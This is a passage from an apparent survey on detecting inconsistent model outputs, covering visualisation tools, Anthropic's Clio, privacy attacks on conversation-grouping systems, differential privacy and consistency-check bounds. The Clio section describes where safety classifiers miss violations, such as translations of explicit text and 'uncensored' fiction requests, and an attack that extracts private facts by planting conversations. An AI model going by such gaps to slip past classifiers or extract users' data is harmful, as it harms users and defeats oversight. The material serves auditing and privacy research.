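A plain table could support most of this. For the shop, each row would show one group, with a typical message, the number of messages, the split between yes and no, and the priority score. Clicking the headphones row would open two columns, with the three customers who got a yes on the left, the three who got a no on the right, and the most similar pair at the top. The analyst could then edit "headphones open, return possible?" in a text box and click a button to run the new version. Each click should run it several times to allow for sampling noise.

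Engineers without such a display do the work by hand. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven engineers who build vision models at a technology company. One described spending an hour or two picking out images and keeping a file of the IDs of those with certain facial features and poor results. The engineers seldom tested a suspected cause of errors before changing the model or its data.

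### Two early tools

Microsoft researchers published ModelTracker in 2015. It displayed a classifier's examples individually and showed an example's nearest neighbours when the user hovered over it, which made it easy to notice similar examples with different outputs. Practitioners used it on their own models over six months. In a controlled experiment, participants preferred it to conventional tools, and their models performed no worse. These results don't show that ModelTracker helped people find more errors.

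Google's What-If Tool automated the search for a conflicting neighbour. When the user clicks on a data point, the tool finds the most similar one that got a different prediction. Its makers call this point a "counterfactual", and Yang and colleagues would call the two an anomaly pair. Wexler's announcement, *The What-If Tool* (2018), gave an example from US census data. A model predicted with 73% confidence that one person earned more than $50,000. The most similar person with the opposite prediction had a slightly different age and another occupation.

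The paper on the tool, by Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, gives the distance behind this search. In symbols, it is

d(a, b) = Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ| / σⱼ + Σₖ mₖ

The first sum covers the numeric features, such as age, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j across the dataset. The second covers only the categorical features on which a and b differ, and mₖ is the probability that two data points drawn at random have the same value of feature k. Users can also choose a version that squares the differences.

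Suppose two people differ in age by five years, and the standard deviation of age is ten years. They also have different occupations, and two random people share an occupation 10% of the time. Their distance is 5/10 + 0.1 = 0.6. If they had the same occupation but different countries of birth, and two random people shared a country of birth 90% of the time, their distance would be 5/10 + 0.9 = 1.4. A difference in country of birth therefore adds nine times as much to the distance as a difference in occupation, although occupation probably reveals more about income. The formula measures how unusual a difference is in the dataset, which may have little to do with whether it should change the answer.

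When a model predicts a number instead of a label, the tool needs a threshold for calling two predictions different. The default is one standard deviation of all the predictions, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from PAIR, the Google initiative behind the tool. If a shop's delivery estimates have a standard deviation of two days, estimates of three and five days count as different, but three and four do not. The user can change the threshold, and a lower one makes sense if a one-day error matters to customers.

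A second census example shows why the display should let users both compare similar people and rerun the model with edited inputs. A neural network gave one person a score of 0.336 for high income, below the cut-off of 0.5. The most similar person above the cut-off was slightly younger, worked more hours a week and had no capital gains, while the first person had gains of $3,411. This is odd, because investment profits usually suggest a higher income. When Wexler and colleagues raised the first person's gains to $20,000 and reran the model, the score rose to 0.991.

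Removing the gains and increasing them both seemed to raise the score, which is confusing. The tool can also rerun a data point at ten evenly spaced values of a feature and plot the scores. The plot showed that the network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income, while having no gains did not clearly indicate either. About 90% of the people in the data had none. Comparing two similar people had revealed a feature worth checking, but it took reruns to find out how the network used it. Even then, the display couldn't establish whether the network was wrong, because small gains may really go with lower incomes in the data.

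A researcher also used the What-If Tool to find a fault in a model in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 data points, edited their features one at a time, reran the model and saw that changing one of the features never affected the output. A bug had stopped that feature from reaching the model in live use, and nobody had noticed for some time. This method did not involve searching for conflicting neighbours.

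The tool has two drawbacks for chat logs. First, its default distance measure ignores any feature whose values are all unique, including long texts, so it could compare two messages by the hour they arrived but not by their wording. An operator can replace this measure with one calculated from embeddings. Second, the search starts from a data point the user has chosen. Google PAIR's tutorial *Find a Counterfactual* explains how to arrange all other points by their distance from the chosen one, but an analyst would first have to find and click on one of the six headphones messages among 30,000.

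### What a map distorts

Many newer systems instead let the analyst start from a projection, which reduces embeddings of, for example, 512 numbers to points on a flat map. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning and found that 16 used t-SNE or a similar projection.

t-SNE gives each pair of inputs a weight pᵢⱼ, which is high if the two are close in the embedding space, and a weight qᵢⱼ, which is high if they are close on the map. It then moves the points around the map to make this sum as small as possible:

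Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

If two close neighbours end up far apart on the map, p is high, q is low and the term is large. If two unrelated inputs end up side by side, p is almost zero and so is the term. t-SNE therefore penalises separating neighbours much more than it penalises placing unrelated inputs together. UMAP, the other common method, links each input to its nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes a sample of unlinked points apart. With both methods, the width of the gap between two clumps is a poor guide to how different their contents are. Subramonyam and Hullman warn that t-SNE without proper tuning can also show structure that does not exist in the data.

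Better tuning can't remove all distortion. In a space with 512 dimensions, 513 messages can all be equally far from each other, but on a flat screen at most three can, at the corners of an equilateral triangle.

This can affect a search for conflicts. For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers and the map drops the third.

| Message | Embedding | Place on the map | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
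| A: "Can I return opened headphones?" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | yes |
| B: "headphones open, return possible?" | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | no |
| C: "Can I return a sealed speaker?" | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1) | yes |
| D: "Can I return downloaded software?" | (2, 1, −5) | (2, 1) | no |

In the embedding space, the straight-line distance between A and B is 1, and every other pair is at least 5 apart. An algorithm that uses the embeddings groups A with B and finds the conflict, with a disagreement of 0.5. On the map, A falls on the same spot as C, and B on the same spot as D. An algorithm that uses map positions therefore forms one group with two yeses and one with two noes. Both groups score 0, so it misses the only conflict.

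If C and D swapped places, the map would instead produce two groups with a disagreement of 0.5 each, and neither would contain two customers with the same question. t-SNE and UMAP keep similar messages together much better than dropping a number does, but they can still cause both kinds of mistake. The groups and their divergence scores should therefore come from the original embeddings, and the map should only display them. It can colour each point by its group's score and draw a line between the two messages of an anomaly pair, so the analyst sees the conflict even if the map places them far apart.

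Some reduction before grouping may help. Yuan and colleagues point out that clustering on all 512 numbers keeps all the information but takes more computation and suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", which means that distances tend to become less informative as dimensions are added. Their system lets the user choose whether to reduce the data first. One engineer who tested it formed 20 groups from the two-dimensional positions, which is the riskier choice for finding conflicts.

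*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to reduce the embeddings of a detector's errors to ten dimensions, groups the errors in that space with HDBSCAN, and makes a separate two-dimensional version for the screen. It uses the original embeddings to decide which correct detections belong with a group of errors. A correct detection joins if its distance to the nearest error in the group is smaller than the average distance between the group's errors and their own nearest neighbours.

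The drawing can also mislead. Yan and colleagues first shaded their map with a smooth density, like a heat map. This coloured areas that contained no detections, which was a problem when users tried to select them. They replaced it with a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each shaded by what it contains.

### Recent systems for vision models

VibE and VISLIX both combine a map with a list of groups. VibE embeds images with CLIP, colours each point by the model's error on that image, and lists the groups in a table sortable by average error. Each row shows the group's size, typical images and a short summary written by a language model. Opening a group shows its best and worst results side by side. Users can also search by text for other images with a suspected problem.

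One engineer used VibE to examine an object detector on about 4,900 photographs. The worst of 50 groups contained fruit at markets. The side-by-side images showed that the detector sometimes drew a box around a single banana and sometimes around the whole pile. The human annotators whose labels served as the correct answers were inconsistent in the same way. The engineer's search for "fruit in market" returned 77 of the group's 109 images. Without those 77, the group's average did not differ significantly from the whole dataset's.

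This case resembles the headphones conflict because similar inputs got inconsistent outputs. It also shows that annotators' labels can be inconsistent in the same way, so the error score can partly measure the annotators' inconsistency. However, using the same images to pick the worst of 50 groups and to compare it with the whole dataset exaggerates the difference, much as sorting did for TopoMap. Making the comparison on new images would be a fairer test.

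VISLIX gives an example of a map revealing a group that a list missed. An expert examining a person detector noticed a dense area on the map that HDBSCAN had not marked as a group. The expert selected it and found many images of people with horses. Only 32% of the detections in this new group were correct, and the errors seemed to come from the horses' heads and legs. HDBSCAN might also leave the six headphones messages ungrouped.

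Groups that users define themselves can be very small. Another expert suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow and searched for it. The resulting group had five false detections and eight missed cars. Its precision was 0.38 and its recall was 0.27, which works out to only three correct detections, far too few for a reliable estimate.

Both systems use language models to describe groups, with mixed results. Yuan and colleagues report vague summaries such as "people in various clothing". In VISLIX, one explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely the detector had found only part of the dog or something was in the way. In the shop's display, a summary such as "questions about returning headphones" would omit whether the headphones had been opened, so the analyst should always be able to see the original messages.

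Yan and colleagues also tested whether the groups helped improve a model. They picked training images that resembled eight problem groups and trained the person detector on them for one more round. Its mean average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.8% with one way of picking the images and to 78.5% with another. An extra round on the original training set lowered it to 72.7%, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain. But they seem to have measured the gain on the same validation images in which the experts had found the groups, so it could be smaller on new images.

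VisMoDAl, a system by Wang and colleagues, tests image captioning models on images altered with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. For a chosen image, it displays caption elements in three layers, with the model's caption for the corrupted image at the top, the human reference captions in the middle, and the model's caption for the clean image at the bottom. Lines connect matching elements. In one example, artificial snow led the model to call a bathtub a sink. The shop could use a similar layout to compare an original message with an edited one.

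Wang and colleagues use UMAP only for the display, and form the groups from this distance:

0.9 × (image distance + caption distance) / 2 + 0.1 × error distance

The error distance is small if two captions deviate from their reference captions in a similar direction. This suits the aim of grouping similar failures, but it would work badly in a search for conflicts because it includes the model's outputs. Two almost identical photographs with an image distance of 0.05 would be about 0.46 apart overall if their caption and error distances were both 0.8.

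An expert used the groups to choose 132 images for training the model to handle snow. This raised the model's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with reference captions, from 1.042 to 1.081. Training on 132 randomly chosen images raised it to 1.078, about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the CIDEr improvement therefore came from training on any snowy images, and the display added little. On ROUGE-L, another caption score, the random images achieved a little over half the gain of the expert's images.

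### Showing repeated text outputs

Twenty answers are harder to look over than 20 photographs because people have to read the answers one at a time. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) address this with heatmaps. They run a language model many times under each condition, such as a polite and a rude version of a prompt. Each condition has its own block, with a column for each response and a row for each feature. The features cover topics, writing styles and formatting, and the shade of each cell shows how strongly the feature is present in that response.

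They decided against a two-dimensional map because it mainly shows which responses are similar. The user would still have to open the responses to learn what they have in common.

In one of their four usage scenarios, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, the same moral philosophy question in a polite, a neutral and a rude form, 100 times each. The model always answered the polite version. The rude version consistently led to refusals, and the neutral version also led to some, which surprised the researchers. A user can see this at a glance because every block has the same rows in the same order.

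The same layout would help the shop's analyst distinguish a wording effect from sampling noise. Suppose the operator reruns each of the six headphones messages ten times and gives each message its own block, with one row for yes and one for no. If the wording determines the answer, three blocks will have a solid row of yeses and three a solid row of noes. If the assistant answers at random, all six blocks will contain a mix of yeses and noes.

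However, the rows would have to show what the assistant decided. Alnouri and colleagues find topics with an algorithm that groups sentences by subject, so it could easily put "we accept opened headphones" and "we do not accept opened headphones" under one topic. All six blocks would then look alike. Sorting the answers by meaning first, as Farquhar and colleagues do, would avoid this.

### What the systems measure

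| System | Inputs | Needs correct outputs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | any dataset the user loads | only for accuracy and some fairness measures | the nearest data point with a different prediction |
| VibE | unaltered images from public datasets | yes | average error in each group |
| VISLIX | unaltered photographs from a public dataset | yes | precision and recall in each group |
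| VisMoDAl | photographs with artificial corruption | yes | errors before and after corruption |
| Visual Fingerprints | mostly prompts written by researchers | no | features of repeated outputs under each condition |

None of these five systems calculates how much a model's outputs disagree within a group of similar inputs. The What-If Tool comes closest to finding pairs of similar inputs that get different outputs without needing an answer key. Its users can load logged inputs, but it searches from one data point at a time. Visual Fingerprints shows disagreement among outputs, but the user has to supply the prompts to compare.

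Average error and divergence can rank groups very differently. If a model gets every input in a group wrong in the same way, the group has the highest possible error and no divergence. The headphones group has an error of 50% and the highest possible divergence for two answers. An operator who doesn't have the correct outputs could still use much of VibE's layout by colouring the points and sorting the table by divergence instead of error.

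### How good the user studies are

Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed 52 papers on such displays, including the What-If Tool. All of the papers relied on case studies, typically with a few experts or an imagined user exploring a dataset. About two-thirds also collected users' opinions. Only eight measured people's performance, such as how quickly or accurately they completed a task, and 19 described or quantified the effect of a user's action on the model or its training.

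Some researchers argue that a case study proves a tool can be useful at least once, but not that it helps on average. A paper can include only the cases that worked, and often doesn't report how long it took to find them. Many papers used well-known datasets and counted it as a success when the display confirmed a pattern that researchers already knew. In several, the experts who had helped design a system also evaluated it.

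The newer systems have many of the same weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues tested VibE with six engineers, who each had a ten-minute introduction and 15 to 20 minutes to explore a public dataset. Yan and colleagues had six experts, none of them co-authors, use VISLIX for half an hour. Neither study had a comparison group working without the system. VisMoDAl's case studies involved two experts, one of whom was a co-author. Alnouri and colleagues took their scenarios from earlier research to check whether the heatmaps showed the known patterns. This is a reasonable first test, but an analyst reading a log doesn't know the pattern in advance.

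The retraining experiments for VISLIX and VisMoDAl are stronger because both compare the chosen images with an alternative. But they measure whether the chosen images improve a model, while an operator looking for conflicts needs to know whether analysts find more real failures in the same time.

Researchers could test the display directly using a log with known conflicts. Half the analysts would use the full display, and the other half would see the same ranked groups in a plain table. The researchers would count how many real conflicts each half confirmed per hour and how many false ones it accepted. Because both halves would get the same ranking, any difference would come from the display.

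It is unclear whether the map would work better than a table. In the VibE study, five of the six engineers began with the table of groups, and the two who used the map most had the smallest dataset, about 1,000 objects. One of them said that text search alone was enough to check an idea quickly. The map helped an expert notice the horses in VISLIX, but a table that also listed ungrouped errors with their nearest neighbours might have revealed them too.

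## Grouping a deployed chatbot's conversations: Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic's Clio system sorts real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, into thousands of groups and displays them on a map (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for and to notice misuse that nobody had thought to look for. An operator could adapt much of it to measure whether Claude answers similar requests consistently, though Anthropic did not build it for that purpose.

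### From conversations to a map

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps.

1. It extracts attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. A program counts simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Its answer is a summary in English of at most two sentences, without proper nouns.
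2. An embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the summaries that lie close together.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so that the name reflects how the group differs from its neighbours.
4. The larger model arranges the groups in a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 similar groups at a time, proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each group to a category.
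5. A display shows the hierarchy as a tree and the conversations on a two-dimensional map.

Each level of the hierarchy is smaller than the one below it by the same factor:

(groups at the top / groups at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

L is the number of levels. With 1,000 groups at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is √0.01 = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 groups. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and merging algorithms for this step but got worse results. They don't disclose how many groups k-means forms, because people running many accounts could use the number to keep their activity too small to form its own group.

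Analysts can colour the map by any attribute, including the share of conversations in which Claude refused. Colouring by refusals comes close to showing divergence. If Claude refused a share r of a group's requests, the disagreement 1 − Σ pₖ² is 2r(1 − r), which is 0.5 when it refused half of them but only 0.18 when it refused 10% or 90%. The groups in the middle of the colour scale are therefore the best place to start looking for conflicts.

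The shop could add its own question, such as "Did the assistant agree to the return?", and colour each group by its share of yes answers. But someone has to think of the question first, and this one wouldn't show whether the assistant gave conflicting answers about vouchers.

### Tests and cost

To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations without access to the topics and then matched each group to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude was evasive about the material and some topics overlapped.

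The test shows that Clio recognises broad topics in machine-written conversations, but finding conflicting answers requires finer distinctions. If Clio grouped questions about returning opened headphones with questions about returning unopened ones, the test would count both as correctly grouped because both are about returns.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They reviewed 5,904 group assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. The reviewers asked whether a conversation matched its group's title, which is also a looser standard than whether two users should get the same answer.

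A run on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. Summarising the conversations accounted for $45 of this. At the same rate, the shop would pay about $15 for its 30,000 messages. Comparing the assistant's answers would cost extra if a model had to sort them by meaning.

### What the summaries leave out

Summarising before grouping solves some of the problems with embedding raw messages. Every summary is in English and in a similar style, so a question in Tamil can be grouped with the same question in English, and a fragment can be grouped with a full sentence. All six headphones messages might be summarised as requests "to find out whether opened headphones can be returned".

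However, a summary can also omit the word that determines the right answer. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked which of several issues was "NOT" one that the colonists had with England. The summary describes a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies and their relationship with England. A user who asked which issue the colonists did have could get the same summary, even though the right answer would differ. Another summary describes a caption about video marketing as one about digital marketing. The ban on proper nouns can cause a similar problem, because questions about two medicines with different brand names could both become questions about "a medicine".

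Summaries also hide typos, missing verbs and odd word order, any of which may have caused the conflict. An operator can group the summaries but should keep each one linked to its original message, so that an analyst can compare the exact wording and rerun it. Clio lets analysts open example conversations from a group, but for private data only employees with an authorised business need can do this.

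Another problem is that the summarising model reads Claude's replies as well as the user's messages. One sample summary in its instructions ends by noting that the AI system refused. If real summaries mention refusals too, Clio may group refused requests separately from similar ones that Claude answered, which would hide the conflict. Tamkin and colleagues reduce this risk by starting the summary for the model with the words "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". Giving the model only the user's messages would be safer for finding these conflicts.

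### Checking the safety classifiers

Anthropic has also used Clio to look for errors in its deployed safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break the company's rules. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For each group, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

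Across groups, average concern and flag rate had a correlation of 0.71, so differences in average concern account for about half of the variation in flag rates (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Tamkin and colleagues then examined the groups where the two measures diverged.

Groups with many flags but low concern scores suggested false alarms. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, requests for help choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

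When a group had a high concern score but few flagged conversations, this suggested that the classifiers were missing violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, even though these translations broke the rules. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

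Comparing two models in this way can reveal errors that divergence would miss, such as classifiers flagging every conversation about Dungeons & Dragons.

The disadvantage is that the second model has to be right. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, after checking it against human ratings of 200 conversations. The rank correlation was 0.84, so people and Claude put the conversations in a similar order. But Anthropic's tools had already flagged half of the 200, and the other half were random. Some of the agreement probably came from telling harmless conversations from obviously worrying ones, and agreement may be lower within a group where everyone is writing dark fiction.

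A conversation can also be concerning without breaking a rule. On the scale that Claude used, a conversation involving potential self-harm is a 4, although the user may have done nothing forbidden. A group of such conversations would look like a classifier failure even if the classifiers had applied the rules correctly. And if the classifiers and the concern score are wrong in the same way, they will agree and the group won't stand out.

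### Groups with mixed flags

The novel group has a disagreement of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 and the roleplay group has 0.43, both close to the maximum of 0.5. The conversations within each group may have differed, so these figures don't establish that the classifiers treated similar conversations inconsistently. For example, one user might have asked for a graphic scene and another for a chapter outline, and Claude might have refused some of the requests.

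The conversations may also have been less alike than the groups' titles suggest. Anthropic's instructions encourage the model that writes the titles to describe harmful content clearly. In the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that a group's title tends to emphasise its most concerning conversations and can sound more severe than a typical conversation in the group. So some of the 40% of conversations in the novel group that the classifiers did not flag may have been fairly mild.

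Group averages can't settle the matter. Suppose the novel group had 100 conversations:

| Explanation | Concern scores | Flagged | Average concern | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conversations | 60 fives, 40 twos | all the fives, none of the twos | 3.8 | 60% |
| Inconsistent treatment | 80 fours, 20 threes | 48 of the fours, 12 of the threes | 3.8 | 60% |

In the first case, the classifiers flagged exactly the conversations that Claude found most concerning. In the second, they flagged 60% of the conversations at each score, so the score doesn't explain their decisions. Clio already has a score for every conversation, so comparing the flagged and unflagged ones within a group would be an easy first check.

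A decisive check would require an authorised reviewer to read each unflagged conversation alongside the most similar flagged one and judge whether the rules call for the same decision on both. If they do for most pairs, the classifiers are inconsistent, and the reviewer can use what-if analysis to look for the cause. If most pairs differ in a way that matters under the rules, the group is too broad. Tamkin and colleagues describe these groups as potential misses, and without such a check the 60% and 31% figures support no stronger claim.

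### Rare cases and unstable groups

Clio finds patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for finding rare but serious cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

The shop's six headphones messages would probably also go unnoticed in a much larger group about returns, because the group's title would describe the majority of its messages. The version of Clio used for research only displays groups that meet a minimum size, and a group of six might be too small.

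Clio works much better when many people do the same thing. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers design studies with it. The appendix includes guidance for them, some of which also applies to a search for conflicts. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence. So the shop's question about returns would need a third option for conversations in which the assistant didn't decide. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to questions about topics, because nobody tested questions about how Claude behaved.

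Running the system twice on the same data also produces different groups. If the disagreement in a group about returns rose from 0.1 in one month to 0.3 in the next, the assistant might have become less consistent, or the algorithm might have grouped the conversations differently. To follow a group over time, an operator should keep its definition fixed. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A customer who asks about delivery and then about opened headphones might appear only under delivery.

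### Privacy measures

Clio has four privacy measures for research. The summarising model leaves out private details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The model that names the groups also leaves out private details. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains some.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these measures on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifiable each text was. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate test set.

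For safety work, Anthropic uses what its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls "a different version of Clio", which drops the minimum group sizes and the final removal step. A small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts and read conversations that have raised concerns. A search for robustness failures would need similar access, because it depends on small groups and exact wording, which the research version removes.

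### How private details can leak

Showing analysts the original wording can expose private details. In *CanaryBench*, Deep Mehta (2026) measured how often descriptions of groups reveal details from single conversations. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, grouped them with k-means and published a description of each group that quoted examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (about 3%) appeared in the descriptions, because each description quoted only a few conversations.

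A minimum group size of 25 and a program that masked recognisable patterns together reduced the leaks to zero. But Mehta had designed the program to recognise strings like the planted ones, so it would probably do worse on details without a standard format, such as a description of someone's job and town. The minimum size also cut the published groups from 54 to 32, and a search for rare conflicts could need the groups that were removed.

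Clio describes groups in new words and doesn't quote users. *CanaryBench* did not test it, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *Cliopatra*, tested a local copy and found that private facts could still leak. They considered an outsider who knows a little about a user, can add conversations to the data and can read the published descriptions. The targets were synthetic medical chats, which they mixed with real conversations from WildChat.

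When the copy ran on Claude models and the outsider knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, the attack identified the disease in up to 39% of the target chats, compared with 22% for a language model guessing from the same facts. Those runs used only about 1,000 chats. In a separate test with 100,000 chats and an outsider who knew five symptoms, a version of the attack that answered only when its confidence was high identified the disease for 2% of the targets and gave no wrong answers.

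Across four families of models, 163 group descriptions revealed a target's disease, and the model that is supposed to remove private descriptions flagged none of them. It often reasoned that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone, although together they can.

Anthropic disagrees with Annamalai and colleagues about how serious the risk is in practice. Before publishing data from the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. The specialists identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an outsider would not know the sampling period in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers or their acquaintances could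 know a study's design, and that malicious users already send Claude large numbers of conversations.

In the audit, the specialists worked only from published data and did not plant any conversations, so it does not refute the attack. The attack succeeded on a small local copy, but that doesn't show how often it would work on Claude's real traffic, where the targeted user's conversation would also have to be in the sample. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially for future studies.

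### Grouping without embeddings

Researchers at Google have looked for stronger guarantees. One approach is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation has much effect on the published result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

M is the system, ε sets the strength of the protection (lower is stricter), and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes Urania, a system similar to Clio that adds this protection to both the grouping and the descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack against Urania with Claude models and a weak setting of ε = 25. Only 48% of the attack's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio.

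*CALLIOPE*, from October 2026, offers the same kind of protection but uses a language model instead of embeddings to form groups. The model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. A program counts the keywords, optionally adding noise for privacy, and keeps the most common ones. The model then proposes topics from these keywords and assigns each summary to a topic or to none. The system repeats this within each topic to find narrower ones.

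This might help with opposites, because a model that reads "opened" and "unopened" can put them under separate topics even if their embeddings are almost identical. Topics such as "returns" could split into "headphones" and then into "opened headphones" if the keyword is common enough at each level. But the model assigns topics from summaries, so a detail the summary omits is lost here too.

The researchers compared *CALLIOPE* with their own versions of Clio and Urania on six datasets of short requests, tweets, film reviews and news articles, none of which came from a chatbot's log. *CALLIOPE*'s groups matched the datasets' existing labels better than Urania's did, and its descriptions made it easier to tell which group a text came from. The two methods did about equally well when a model had to pick out the text that didn't belong with the others. *CALLIOPE* costs more because the language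 model processes each text several times. On a dataset of over a million short requests, it cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

The privacy guarantee conflicts with a search for rare failures. At the strictest setting tested, ε = 0.1, removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, ignoring the tiny δ. For all six headphones messages, the limit is e^0.6, or about 1.8. The published topics would look almost the same whether or not those six customers had written in. An analyst using the private version also can't see which conversation belongs to which topic, and so couldn't compare the answers. An operator searching its own log could use the version without noise and restrict who sees the results.

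### Uses in 2026

AI companies now use such systems mainly for research on how people use their products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on three studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. The researchers saw only groups and counts. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could misrepresent conversations without anyone noticing. Questions that had worked well on WildChat sometimes produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic separately analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code.

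Google has a similar programme. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, studied 15 million interactions with Google's AI products to see how people use them in the economy. According to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, the analysis relies on OCTO, a Google DeepMind tool that organises large collections of conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues also describe systems at Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's system, which it has used for health conversations, summarises and groups conversations much as Clio does. OpenAI's system sorts conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 fixed labels. Fixed labels can't reveal unexpected topics, but they make it easier to compare results from month to month.

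These studies describe what people ask for and how they work with AI. None was meant to measure whether similar requests got conflicting answers, but METR's design could be useful for that. Its sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare the two periods. An operator could make the same comparison for a fixed group of similar requests to see whether an update had removed old conflicts or created new ones.

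## When a difference is a failure, and which failures the method misses

An analyst who finds two similar messages with conflicting answers can show that the model made a mistake with a short argument:

1. The two messages have the same correct answer.
2. The model's answers to them conflict.
3. Therefore, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this argument to test models whose decisions are too hard for people to grade. One is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues transformed each of 200,000 such positions in seven ways. The ratings of equivalent boards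 differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%.

The rules of chess guarantee the first premise, so a large difference in ratings has to be an error. For two customers' messages, the analyst has to check the premise case by case.

### How many answers must be wrong

The same argument gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose a group has n outputs and one correct answer, and the most common answer appears m times. The correct answer can't appear more than m times, so

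number of wrong outputs ≥ n − m

The headphones group has three yeses and three noes, so at least three answers are wrong. The voucher group has 340 yeses and 60 noes, so at least 60 are wrong, and if the noes are right, 340 are wrong. These minimums include every kind of error, such as those caused by sampling noise, and not just robustness failures.

It also extends to a whole log. Let p be the share of messages that got a minority answer within their group, q the share that got a wrong answer, and w the share that belong to groups whose most common answer is wrong. If every group has one correct answer, then

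p ≤ q ≤ p + w

For example, if p is 2% and w is 5%, between 2% and 7% of the answers are wrong. *ALIVE* (2026) proves a similar limit for data sources that label the same items. The operator can calculate p from the log but needs correct answers to find w. Without them, the operator can't safely assume that the minority answer is the wrong one.

When a question has up to ℓ acceptable answers, the operator subtracts the ℓ largest counts from the total instead of only the largest. Suppose ten customers ask which headphones are best for running, and the assistant recommends model A five times, B three times and C twice. If only one model is suitable, at least five answers are wrong. If two are suitable, at least two are wrong, and if all three are, there may be no errors. The most common answer also becomes less trustworthy as ℓ grows. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves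 that it can be wrong only if at least 1/(ℓ + 1) of the answers are wrong, which is half of them when there is one correct answer and a third when there are two.

### Why a perfect model also produces conflicting pairs

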